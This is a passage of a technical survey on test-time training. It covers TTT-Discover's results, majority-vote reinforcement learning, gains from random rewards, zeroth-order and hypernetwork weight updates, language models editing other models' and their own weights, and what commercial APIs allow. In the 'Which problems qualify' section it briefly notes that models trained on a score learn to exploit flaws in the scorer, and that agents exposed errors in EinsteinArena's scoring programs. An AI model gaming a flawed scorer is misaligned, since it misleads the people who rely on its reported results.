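Q is the best reward the model has reached by building on that solution, or the solution's own reward if the model has not built on it yet. The second term is a bonus that favors solutions the model has rarely built on. P is larger for solutions ranked higher in the archive, and "range" is the gap between the archive's best and worst rewards. T counts how often the model has built on any solution, n counts how often it has built on this one or its descendants, and c is a constant set to 1. After 15 uses, a solution's bonus is divided by 16, so the system turns to less explored solutions unless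 Q is very high. Similar rules in game-playing programs use the average result for Q, but only the best result matters here.

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a LoRA adapter of rank 32. Each run had 50 training steps. At each step, the system picked eight starting solutions, sampled 64 attempts from each, and took one gradient step on all 512. A run cost about $500, or roughly two cents per attempt, on Tinker, a hosted service that takes training steps on a user's instructions. This estimate assumes an average attempt has a prompt of 3,000 tokens and an output of 16,000 tokens.

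### Trained and frozen models compared

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with two methods that use the same model without changing its weights. One takes the best of many independent attempts. The other, OpenEvolve, is an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and puts earlier solutions into the model's prompts. Each method had 25,600 attempts, the same number that a TTT-Discover training run uses.

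Their main mathematical problem was one that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. For large n, the smallest achievable count for the most common difference is a fixed fraction of n, but nobody knows the exact fraction. According to *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, a table of record bounds, the upper bound fell from 0.5 in 1955 to 0.380927 in 2016, and the lower bound is 0.379005. The model writes a program that searches for a split in the form of a step function, and the system lets the program run for up to ten minutes.

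| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | OpenEvolve | 25,600 frozen attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
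| TriMul kernel, Nvidia A100 (µs, lower) | 4,531 | – | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul kernel, Nvidia H100 (µs, lower) | 1,371 | – | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode kernel (µs, lower) | 1,654 | – | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | – | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | – | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

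The autocorrelation inequalities are related problems about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. TTT-Discover set a record on the first but not the second. In circle packing, where the goal is to fit circles into a square with the largest total radius, it matched the best known results for 26 and 32 circles.

Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors. TriMul performs an operation used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. TTT-Discover timed programs only on the H100 during training, but the resulting TriMul kernels also beat the best human entries on three other processors, including the A100. The contest's organisers found the strategy similar to the best human entry's but better executed, and warned that its use of low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. On MLA-Decode, a kernel used to run DeepSeek's language models, TTT-Discover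 did not beat the best human entry on any of three test machines. The table shows the result for the first machine.

AtCoder runs programming contests based on industrial planning problems. TTT-Discover's programs would have won both contests, which were already over. In contest 39, the margin would have been 65 points out of 567,000, and TTT-Discover started from an earlier AI system's program that would have placed fifth. In the biology task, a program removes measurement noise from counts of gene activity in single cells. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, noted that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight.

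The frozen model did surprisingly well on the Erdős problem, where its best independent attempt also beat AlphaEvolve's record. The comparison with OpenEvolve is less informative because OpenEvolve's prompts grow very long, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that their 32,768-token limit cut off many of its attempts before the model finished answering. They left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original software.

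Independent attempts are a weak comparison too, because they never build on earlier solutions. An experiment on the H100 kernel separates the effect of reuse from that of training:

| Version | Fastest kernel (µs) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Simpler rule for choosing starting solutions | 1,329 |
| β fixed at 2 | 1,484 |
| Training on average reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse of solutions, no training | 2,061 |
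| Training, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Training on average reward, no reuse | 5,329 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

Reuse alone, which requires only the ability to send prompts, cut the runtime by 61%, while training alone barely reduced it. Adding training with the full method to reuse cut the runtime by another 42%, enough to beat the best human kernel, but adding training on average reward cut it by only another 4%. These are single runs on one problem, and the researchers note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

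*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader comparison, using smaller Qwen3 models and averaging over three runs. It compares TTT-Discover with SimpleTES, which reuses earlier solutions with a frozen model, again with 25,600 attempts each. TTT-Discover was mostly ahead, but often only slightly. With 8 billion parameters, it reached 0.380995 on the Erdős problem, compared with 0.381006 for the frozen model. On denoising lung cells, the frozen 8-billion-parameter model was well ahead, with 0.712 against 0.647. With 14 billion parameters, TTT-Discover led on that task by 0.701 to 0.697 but trailed slightly on a matrix-construction problem. The paper gives no measure of variation for these averages, so the small differences may be noise.

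Favouring the best attempts so strongly can also make the model abandon promising directions too early. To counter this, CURIO gives a bonus to unusual tokens that lead to hidden states a small helper network failed to predict. This raised a 235-billion-parameter model's score on the matrix problem from 0.785 to 0.928. CURIO therefore needs access to the model's hidden states as well as the ability to train the model.

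### Which records still stand

TTT-Discover's Erdős record was beaten within weeks. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that an agent that repeatedly revises a program reached 0.380874 after only 40 rounds. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents then reached 0.380871 on EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents share solutions and build on one another's work, and that SimpleTES later found a construction with 0.380868. By September, a system that searches the web while it works was looking for the code behind constructions of about 0.38086, according to *EvoDuet* (2026).

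SimpleTES uses a single gpt-oss model and keeps nothing from one run to the next, according to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). SimpleTES's record therefore suggests that a frozen model from the same family can do as well on this problem as one that trains on it. But the published scores do not show how much computation each system used, and later systems could draw on TTT-Discover's published solution.

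Other records have also been beaten. EinsteinArena's agents improved the bound for the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. Aster cut the H100 kernel's runtime from 1,161 to 1,114 µs and raised the denoising score on blood cells from 0.709 to 0.711. CURIO has since averaged 0.716 on the same cells, so a method that updates the weights leads again on that task. Bicker gives no times for the A100 or the other two processors, and none of these later papers reports AtCoder scores, so on this evidence those results have not been beaten.

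### When nobody can score the answer

A system solving a school mathematics problem for the first time has no answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own majority vote instead. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most frequent one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The model then trains on 32 of the answers. Unlike TTT-Discover, the method trains on all the questions in a benchmark together, going through them many times.

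Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. A few results were slightly worse after training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

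What happens when the majority is wrong? Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model makes eight attempts:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 9 and 20 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.375. Subtracting it from each reward gives the three attempts that wrongly answered 15 an advantage of 0.625 and each of the others −0.375. The update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, so 15 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking answers with external tools before rewarding them.

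Zuo and colleagues point out that many rewards are right even when the vote is wrong, which they call a "lucky hit". In the example, 7, 9 and 20 correctly get a reward of 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME, the voted answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were right because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. The 92% makes the signal look better than it is, though, because whenever the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

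Taking more samples does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the random error of a small vote from the error that remains however many votes there are. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 40% of the time. The majority of three attempts is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time. If each attempt were right 60% of the time, those majorities would instead be right 65% and 73% of the time. Without outside information, the system cannot distinguish the two cases, because a strong majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong. This protects against weak majorities but would still reward a wrong answer that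 most attempts agree on.

### Gains from random rewards

A more basic objection is that some models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The majority-vote method also had some of its best results with this model and benchmark. Perhaps any training would have brought out an ability the model already had.

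Some of the majority-vote results fit this suspicion. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of those of medium difficulty. The model probably had trouble with something other than mathematics, such as finishing its answers within the limit of about 3,000 tokens. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after, when it solved 71% of them.

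Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. One explanation is clipping, a standard cap on how far each update can change a token's probability. The cap may favour habits the model already has, here reasoning in the style of computer code. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers replies that clipping has too small an effect for the model to learn anything from it, and that strong models from other families also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

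*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the effects of random rewards to the starting model and the prompt. Two starting models changed by different amounts when they trained on identical attempts with random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also had very different effects depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Its explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates happen to reinforce. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

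The best evidence that the majority vote adds something comes from models that gain little from random rewards. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards, whereas Llama 3.1 8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 with majority voting. The experiments used different prompts and settings, so the difference between these results does not measure how much the vote adds. For Qwen2.5-Math, a large part of the gain may come from something other than the vote. This doubt about the source of the gain matters less for TTT-Discover, because anyone can time its kernels or check its bounds, whatever made the model improve.

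### Which problems qualify

TTT-Discover needs a problem that a computer can score reliably. A model that trains on a score will also learn to exploit flaws in it. The operators of EinsteinArena check their scoring programs by hand and have had to revise them when agents exposed errors in special cases.

The reward also has to be continuous, so that partial progress counts. If all 64 attempts in a group fail and score 0, they all have a weight of 1 and an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. A proof graded only as right or wrong gives no signal until the model happens to find a correct one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such problems the most important direction for future work. Majority voting works with rewards of 0 and 1 only because the model can already produce the right answer fairly often. Its gains on MATH-500 were 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the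 hardest.

Finally, the answer has to be worth the expense. Besides the $500 for the model, each run has to score 25,600 attempts. If every program in a mathematics run used its full ten minutes, scoring would take 178 days of computing time, which would have to be spread over many machines. Scoring that many attempts is infeasible when each one takes hours. The cost makes sense for something people will use many times, such as a kernel that runs constantly in a data centre. Better denoising could also pay for itself, since a single sequencing run costs thousands of dollars and cleaner data reduces the need for deeper sequencing.

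## Why a model's outputs are not enough to update its weights

A customer of a hosted model can often tell how wrong an answer was. Some interfaces return the probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the text, and a customer who receives only text can still grade the answers. But neither the probabilities nor the grades show which of the model's several billion weights to change, or in which direction.

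Updating a model's weights usually requires a loss, the gradient of that loss with respect to every weight, and write access, which is the ability to change the weights of the model that will answer. A black-box API returns outputs but gives no access to the weights. Its users can generally get a loss. If the API returns the probability of the correct token, they can compute the loss from it. Otherwise, they can estimate that probability by sending the same prompt 100 times and counting how often the token appears. They have no write access, because the weights are on the provider's machines. They also can't work out the gradient, which is less obvious but can be shown with a model small enough to calculate by hand.

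### A gradient worked out by hand

The model has two tokens in its vocabulary and two matrices. An inner matrix M turns the input x into inner activations Mx, and an output matrix U turns those into one score per token, UMx. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Let x be (1, 2), and let both matrices be the identity, which leaves any vector unchanged. The scores are then 1 and 2, and the probabilities are

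e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.269 and e²/(e¹ + e²) = 0.731

Suppose the first token is correct, so the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. The backward pass starts by subtracting the correct answer, written as (1, 0), from the probabilities:

error = (0.269, 0.731) − (1, 0) = (−0.731, 0.731)

This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the two scores. Raising the first score would lower the loss, and raising the second would increase it. A user who received both probabilities could compute the error without knowing anything else about the model.

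The gradient for M takes more:

gradient for M = Uᵀ · error · xᵀ

The backward pass has to carry the error back through U and combine it with the vector that entered M. The result is a matrix with rows (−0.731, −1.462) and (0.731, 1.462). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the scores from (1, 2) to (1.366, 1.634), and the probability of the correct token rises from 0.269 to 0.433.

In this example the user chose x, so U is the only thing they lack. In a real model, M might be in the tenth of 36 blocks. The vector entering it would be an inner activation that the provider does not return, and the error would have to pass back through the weights of 26 more blocks to reach M.

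### Two models with the same outputs

A user cannot work out U from the model's outputs, however many queries they make. A second model, whose M is half the identity and whose U is twice the identity, gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every input, because the factors cancel. But the same training step has a very different effect on it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
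| Inner matrix M | Identity | Half the identity |
| Output matrix U | Identity | Twice the identity |
| Probability of the correct token before the step | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| First row of the gradient for M | (−0.731, −1.462) | (−1.462, −2.924) |
| Change in the two scores after the step | +0.366, −0.366 | +1.462, −1.462 |
| Probability of the correct token after the step | 0.433 | 0.873 |

Model B's larger U doubles the gradient for M, then doubles the effect of the new M on the scores, so the scores move four times as far. A procedure that used only outputs would have to return the same gradient for both models, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

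A smaller learning rate would make up for the difference in this pair, but not in general. In a third model, the first row of M is halved, the second is doubled, and the columns of U are adjusted to compensate. Its outputs are again identical to model A's, but a step on M moves its first score 16 times as far as its second, whereas in model A both move equally far. Changing the learning rate scales both moves by the same factor, so it can't correct for this difference.

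Ordinary language models have the same freedom. In a standard attention layer, there is no nonlinear step between the matrix that produces the values and the matrix that processes the attention output, so doubling one and halving the other changes no output. Training produces one of many sets of weights that give identical outputs, so the outputs can't be used to determine which set the model has.

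### Estimating the gradient from losses

Someone who can change the weights can estimate a gradient without a backward pass. The simplest way is to nudge the weights in a random direction, see whether the loss goes up or down, and step accordingly. This is zeroth-order optimisation. *FZOO* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which w stands for all the weights, z for a random direction and ε for a small number:

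estimated gradient = z · [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

For model A, let ε be 0.01 and let z be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The loss is 1.2987 when εz is added to M and 1.3279 when it is subtracted. Dividing the difference by 2ε, or 0.02, gives −1.46. Multiplying z by this number gives an estimated gradient with rows (−1.46, −1.46) and (1.46, −1.46). The last of the four numbers has the wrong sign, and two others are twice as large as they should be. A step using this estimate with a learning rate of 0.1 still raises the probability of the correct token to 0.330, compared with 0.433 for the true gradient.

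MeZO, a method from 2023, applied this to large language models. It stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates the random direction from it when needed, because storing the direction itself would take as much memory as the model. According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), MeZO came within one point of full fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks using a twelfth of the memory.

The estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows, because it always points along the random direction z, which in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. With d weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/362 for an adapter of 131,072 parameters and about 1/90,000 for a model of 8 billion. Averaging over N directions reduces the noise but takes N times as much computation, so MeZO uses one direction per step and takes many steps. MeZO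 probably works on large models for the same reason LoRA does, which is that adapting a pretrained model to a task needs few directions.

Most later work tries to choose better directions or get more out of each forward pass. *ConMeZO* (Behric, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws directions from a cone around a running average of earlier steps, where the true gradient is more likely to be, and trains up to twice as fast as MeZO. *GRZO* (2026) gets B effective directions from the same number of forward passes and cuts the variance of the estimate to 1/B of MeZO's. *AdaMeZO* (2026) adapts its steps to the shape of the loss, as the Adam optimiser does, and reports an average gain of 1.2 points over MeZO. Its largest gain, 4.2 points, was in classifying questions by topic.

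The loss can also be a score that has no gradient of its own. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a closely related family of methods for reasoning models. These methods randomly perturb the model's weights, sample answers from the perturbed model, and score them with an automatic checker. They could use the same kind of reward as TTT-Discover without running a backward pass.

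None of this helps a black-box user, because both losses come from altered versions of the model. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) counts four full rewrites of the weights in a typical MeZO-style step: one for each of the two nudges, one to restore the original weights and one for the update. However, a provider could in principle let a customer choose a seed and a step size, and report the loss after each change. The customer could then train the model without seeing its weights, but only because the provider had granted a form of write access.

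### Adapters produced in one forward pass

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Several recent systems use one to turn a text directly into a LoRA adapter. *Parametric Skills* (2026), which does this for written descriptions of skills, gives the general form:

adapter = h(g(s))

Here, s is the text, g is a frozen encoder that turns the text into a vector, and h is the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork outputs a long list of numbers, which the system reshapes into the matrices A and B for each layer and loads into the frozen language model. Generating the matrices for a new text takes one forward pass and no training.

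The designs differ mainly in what the hypernetwork receives. These descriptions come from *LatentSkill* (2026) and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which introduces CLIK:

| System | What the hypernetwork receives | How it produces the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA | A task description, plus labels for the layer and matrix | One small shared network, which does not model how layers interact |
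| Generative Adapter | The language model's hidden states | A separate generator for each layer |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A document | An encoder that handles each layer independently |
| SHINE | Hidden states of special memory tokens placed after the document, at every layer | A hypernetwork, with an extra LoRA on the language model to help it read |
| CLIK | A learned mixture of hidden states from all layers | A Transformer that generates all the adapter's weights together |

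These systems avoid gradients only when handling a request. To train the hypernetwork beforehand, their developers backpropagate the loss through the frozen language model and the generated adapter to the hypernetwork's weights. As with the outer loop of TTT-E2E, the compute-intensive part happens in advance and requires full access to the language model. Three of the designs in the table also need the language model's hidden states every time they generate an adapter.

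Generated adapters differ in structure from trained ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with adapters fine-tuned on the same kind of material. The generated adapters concentrated their effect in fewer directions and were much more alike from one document to another, while fine-tuned adapters for different documents were nearly at right angles to each other. This matters when a system has to combine many documents without storing an adapter for each. Yang and colleagues got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal vectors and generating one adapter from the mixture than by merging the finished adapters.

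*vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly. A supervisor comments on the agent's work in ordinary language, and the hypernetwork converts the comments into new weights, so the agent's behaviour changes from one round to the next without a training step.

An adapter is made for particular matrices, so it may not suit another model with the same outputs. The change to M that raised the correct token's probability to 0.433 in model A raises it to 0.614 in model B, because model B's U doubles the effect. Someone who knew only the outputs could not tell which probability to expect, and could not load the adapter into the model anyway.

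### Editing weights by hand

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported that a language model could edit another model's weights by reasoning about them (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and asked it to improve Qwen's mathematics without gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

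The small model had a known fault. On 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and never gave an answer. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs from the published logs how Astra dealt with this:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair with a productive and a repetitive version of the same reasoning.
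2. It ran them through the model and averaged the hidden states for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" u.
3. It looked at the last matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix adds something to the hidden state, and part of that points along u.
4. It replaced w with w − α(u · w)u in the 64 columns per layer that pushed hardest towards looping.

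Setting α to 1 removes a column's push towards looping. Doing this to every column raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. The final edit set α to 6, so a column that had added 1 unit along u now subtracted 5, and accuracy rose to 55%. The same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%. In each layer, the change has the form uvᵀ, where v holds one number per column, which makes it a rank-one LoRA adapter, except that no optimiser trained it.

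The result is real, but critics have raised good objections to its presentation. Takehi and colleagues wrote that Astra edits weights "natively", but Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra relied on the raw numbers alone only for toy networks with up to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the search took 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage.

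Takehi and colleagues also acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that there was one attempt for each budget of forward passes, and that more passes did not always help, since the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1% with 25 passes.

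The most important objection for someone without access to the weights is that they can avoid the fault by changing a setting. *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (Novaknown, 2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long-form reasoning switched off, which is how Qwen ships it. The edit therefore did about as well as a setting that any user can change.

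Others got the same effect with simpler tools. Barry noticed that Astra had spent 15 minutes finding u and about eight hours choosing v by trial and error. Choosing v is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The goal is to find the smallest numbers that push the hidden state away from u on tokens inside a loop and leave it almost unchanged on productive tokens. A solver needs about a minute for each run.

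| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval (following instructions) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

The method in the last row uses no language model to find the edit and does nearly as well. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that adds a fixed direction to the hidden states as the model runs. The paper does credit Astra for choosing short artificial texts, which gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural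 network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent researcher would have made the same edit, and that training remains the best way to update a model.

### Networks written from nothing

In another experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of Breakout, in one reply and without tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the 517 in the original experiment. A network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning scored 25, but this was probably a weak baseline.

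The written networks were ordinary programs in another form. The original network had only 815 nonzero weights. Some units computed where the ball would land, and others moved the paddle there. Two language models independently translated one of Astra's networks back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested.

Most tasks that people train networks for can't be reduced to a short program. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training of the same network. This test is more relevant to adapting language models than Breakout is, because the style of a document or the pattern in a set of examples is much more like handwriting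 than like Breakout.

Reading weights has similar limits. When Goworek and colleagues showed Astra networks they had trained themselves for three games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a target. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the model it tested as reading weights through local arithmetic combined with prior expectations, and warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests that strictly limits trial and error, finds that models can write small control networks but cannot yet repair or compress a large language model without serious damage elsewhere.

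### Models that edit themselves

Two papers from later in November gave a model access to its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. In each session, the model received its marked answers to practice maths problems and wrote Python code to inspect and change its weights. It had 20 batches of test runs. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the sessions used only forward passes.

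In the main experiment, the system tested each finished edit once on practice problems that the session could not use, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The model withdrew the edit in five of eight sessions. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It only added 0.5, in every linear-attention layer, to a parameter that helps set how fast old content fades.

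Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Three submitted edits would arrive in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance. The gain is again connected with unfinished answers, because fewer answers ran past the limit of 16,384 tokens after the edit. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear with a higher limit or a setting that discourages repetition.

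The repair experiment is a clearer example of what access to weights adds, because the outputs showed that the model was broken but finding the fault required reading the weights. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the model solved none of 200 problems. They told an undamaged copy only that some values were corrupted. The copy compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical weight, and found a ratio of 1,397 in layer 30 and no more than about 162 in any other matrix. After it capped the extreme values, the damaged model solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The copy had also capped weights in 19 healthy matrices, and its change to layer 30 alone would have restored the score to 55%.

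Smaller models failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which a model's edits to its own weights accumulate over generations. In every generation, eight sessions of Qwen3.8-27B each write a program that constructs a low-rank change to the weights. The system tests all eight changes on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one if it helps. The edited model then writes the next round of programs.

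Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On 500 other problems not used in the selection, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The smaller gain is the better estimate, since picking the best of eight candidates favours lucky ones. The third generation's edit improved the score on the hidden problems by only two answers, and the fifth generation brought no gain. This is some evidence that a model can improve itself this way more than once, but the improvement is small for the amount of testing it took.

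### Gradients are optional, write access is not

These methods show that a backward pass is not strictly necessary for changing a model's weights during use. They differ in what they require at the moment of the change:

| Method | Backward pass | Information from inside the model | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | Yes | Weights and activations | Yes |
| Zeroth-order step | No | None; losses are enough | Yes |
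| Generated adapter | No, but needed earlier to train the generator | Hidden states, in most designs | Yes, to load the adapter |
| Edit by a language model | No | Weights and usually activations | Yes |

Write access is the only requirement that appears in every row. This is partly true by definition, since updating a model means changing it. Still, a better way of finding updates will not by itself help black-box users. Even if a provider published the exact gradient for every prompt, its customers would still get their answers from the old weights.

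Gradients remain the usual way to choose that change because one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes, gives a direction for every weight at once. A zeroth-order step also takes two forward passes but measures the slope in only one random direction. The edits by language models took hours of testing and succeeded most clearly on faults with a simple cause, such as a loop or a block of corrupted numbers. Generated adapters are the most practical alternative when a system needs a new adapter for every document, but they rely on gradients computed earlier.

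### Training a different model on the outputs

Users without access to a model's weights can apply test-time training only indirectly, by training an open-weight model to imitate the first model's answers. They hold the open model's weights, so they can then adapt it to each request.

This adapts only the imitation. In the small example, a user could send enough inputs to work out the combined effect of U and M, then build a copy with exactly the same probabilities. Suppose the copy were model A and the provider's model were model B. One training step would raise the copy's probability for the correct token from 0.269 to 0.433. The same step on the provider's model would have raised it to 0.873, but that model remains untrained and still gives 0.269. A copy of a real language model is also imperfect from the start, so the gain from adapting it has to make up for what was lost in copying.

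## What commercial interfaces let a user do

Companies offer language models through five main kinds of interface. In order of increasing access, these return text only, return text with token probabilities, run fine-tuning jobs, let users direct individual training steps, or provide the weights for download. The first two do not let users change the weights. A fine-tuning job changes them, but usually too slowly for test-time training. Only the last two let users take a gradient step during a task.

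### Text, and sometimes probabilities

GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images and returns text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so token probabilities are unavailable for those two. The guide does not yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

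When probabilities are available, the response gives the log-probability of each token in the answer and of some alternatives, as OpenAI's *Create a model response* specifies. These values cover only text that the model wrote. A user who wants the loss on a document would have to send its opening, request one more token, look for the true next token among the alternatives, and repeat this for each token that follows. For a document of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 1,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens. The method fails whenever the true token is not among the alternatives, and it doesn't provide a gradient.

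Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API, though it invites interested customers to ask their Anthropic contact. It provides an interface for software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that this interface silently ignores most unsupported settings, and the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the request for token probabilities among the ignored settings. A program that asks for probabilities therefore gets an answer without them and no error message.

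The evidence on Google is older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported on Google's forum that requesting probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface produced an error. A reply confirmed that the interface did not support them yet. This exchange does not show what Google's own interface returns for current models.

### Managed fine-tuning jobs

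In a managed fine-tuning job, the provider carries out the whole training run. The customer uploads examples, chooses a base model and a few settings, and later receives access to the trained model. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes one such service on Amazon's cloud platform, in which a customer supplied prompts paired with ideal answers and Amazon trained a copy of the model that only that customer could use.

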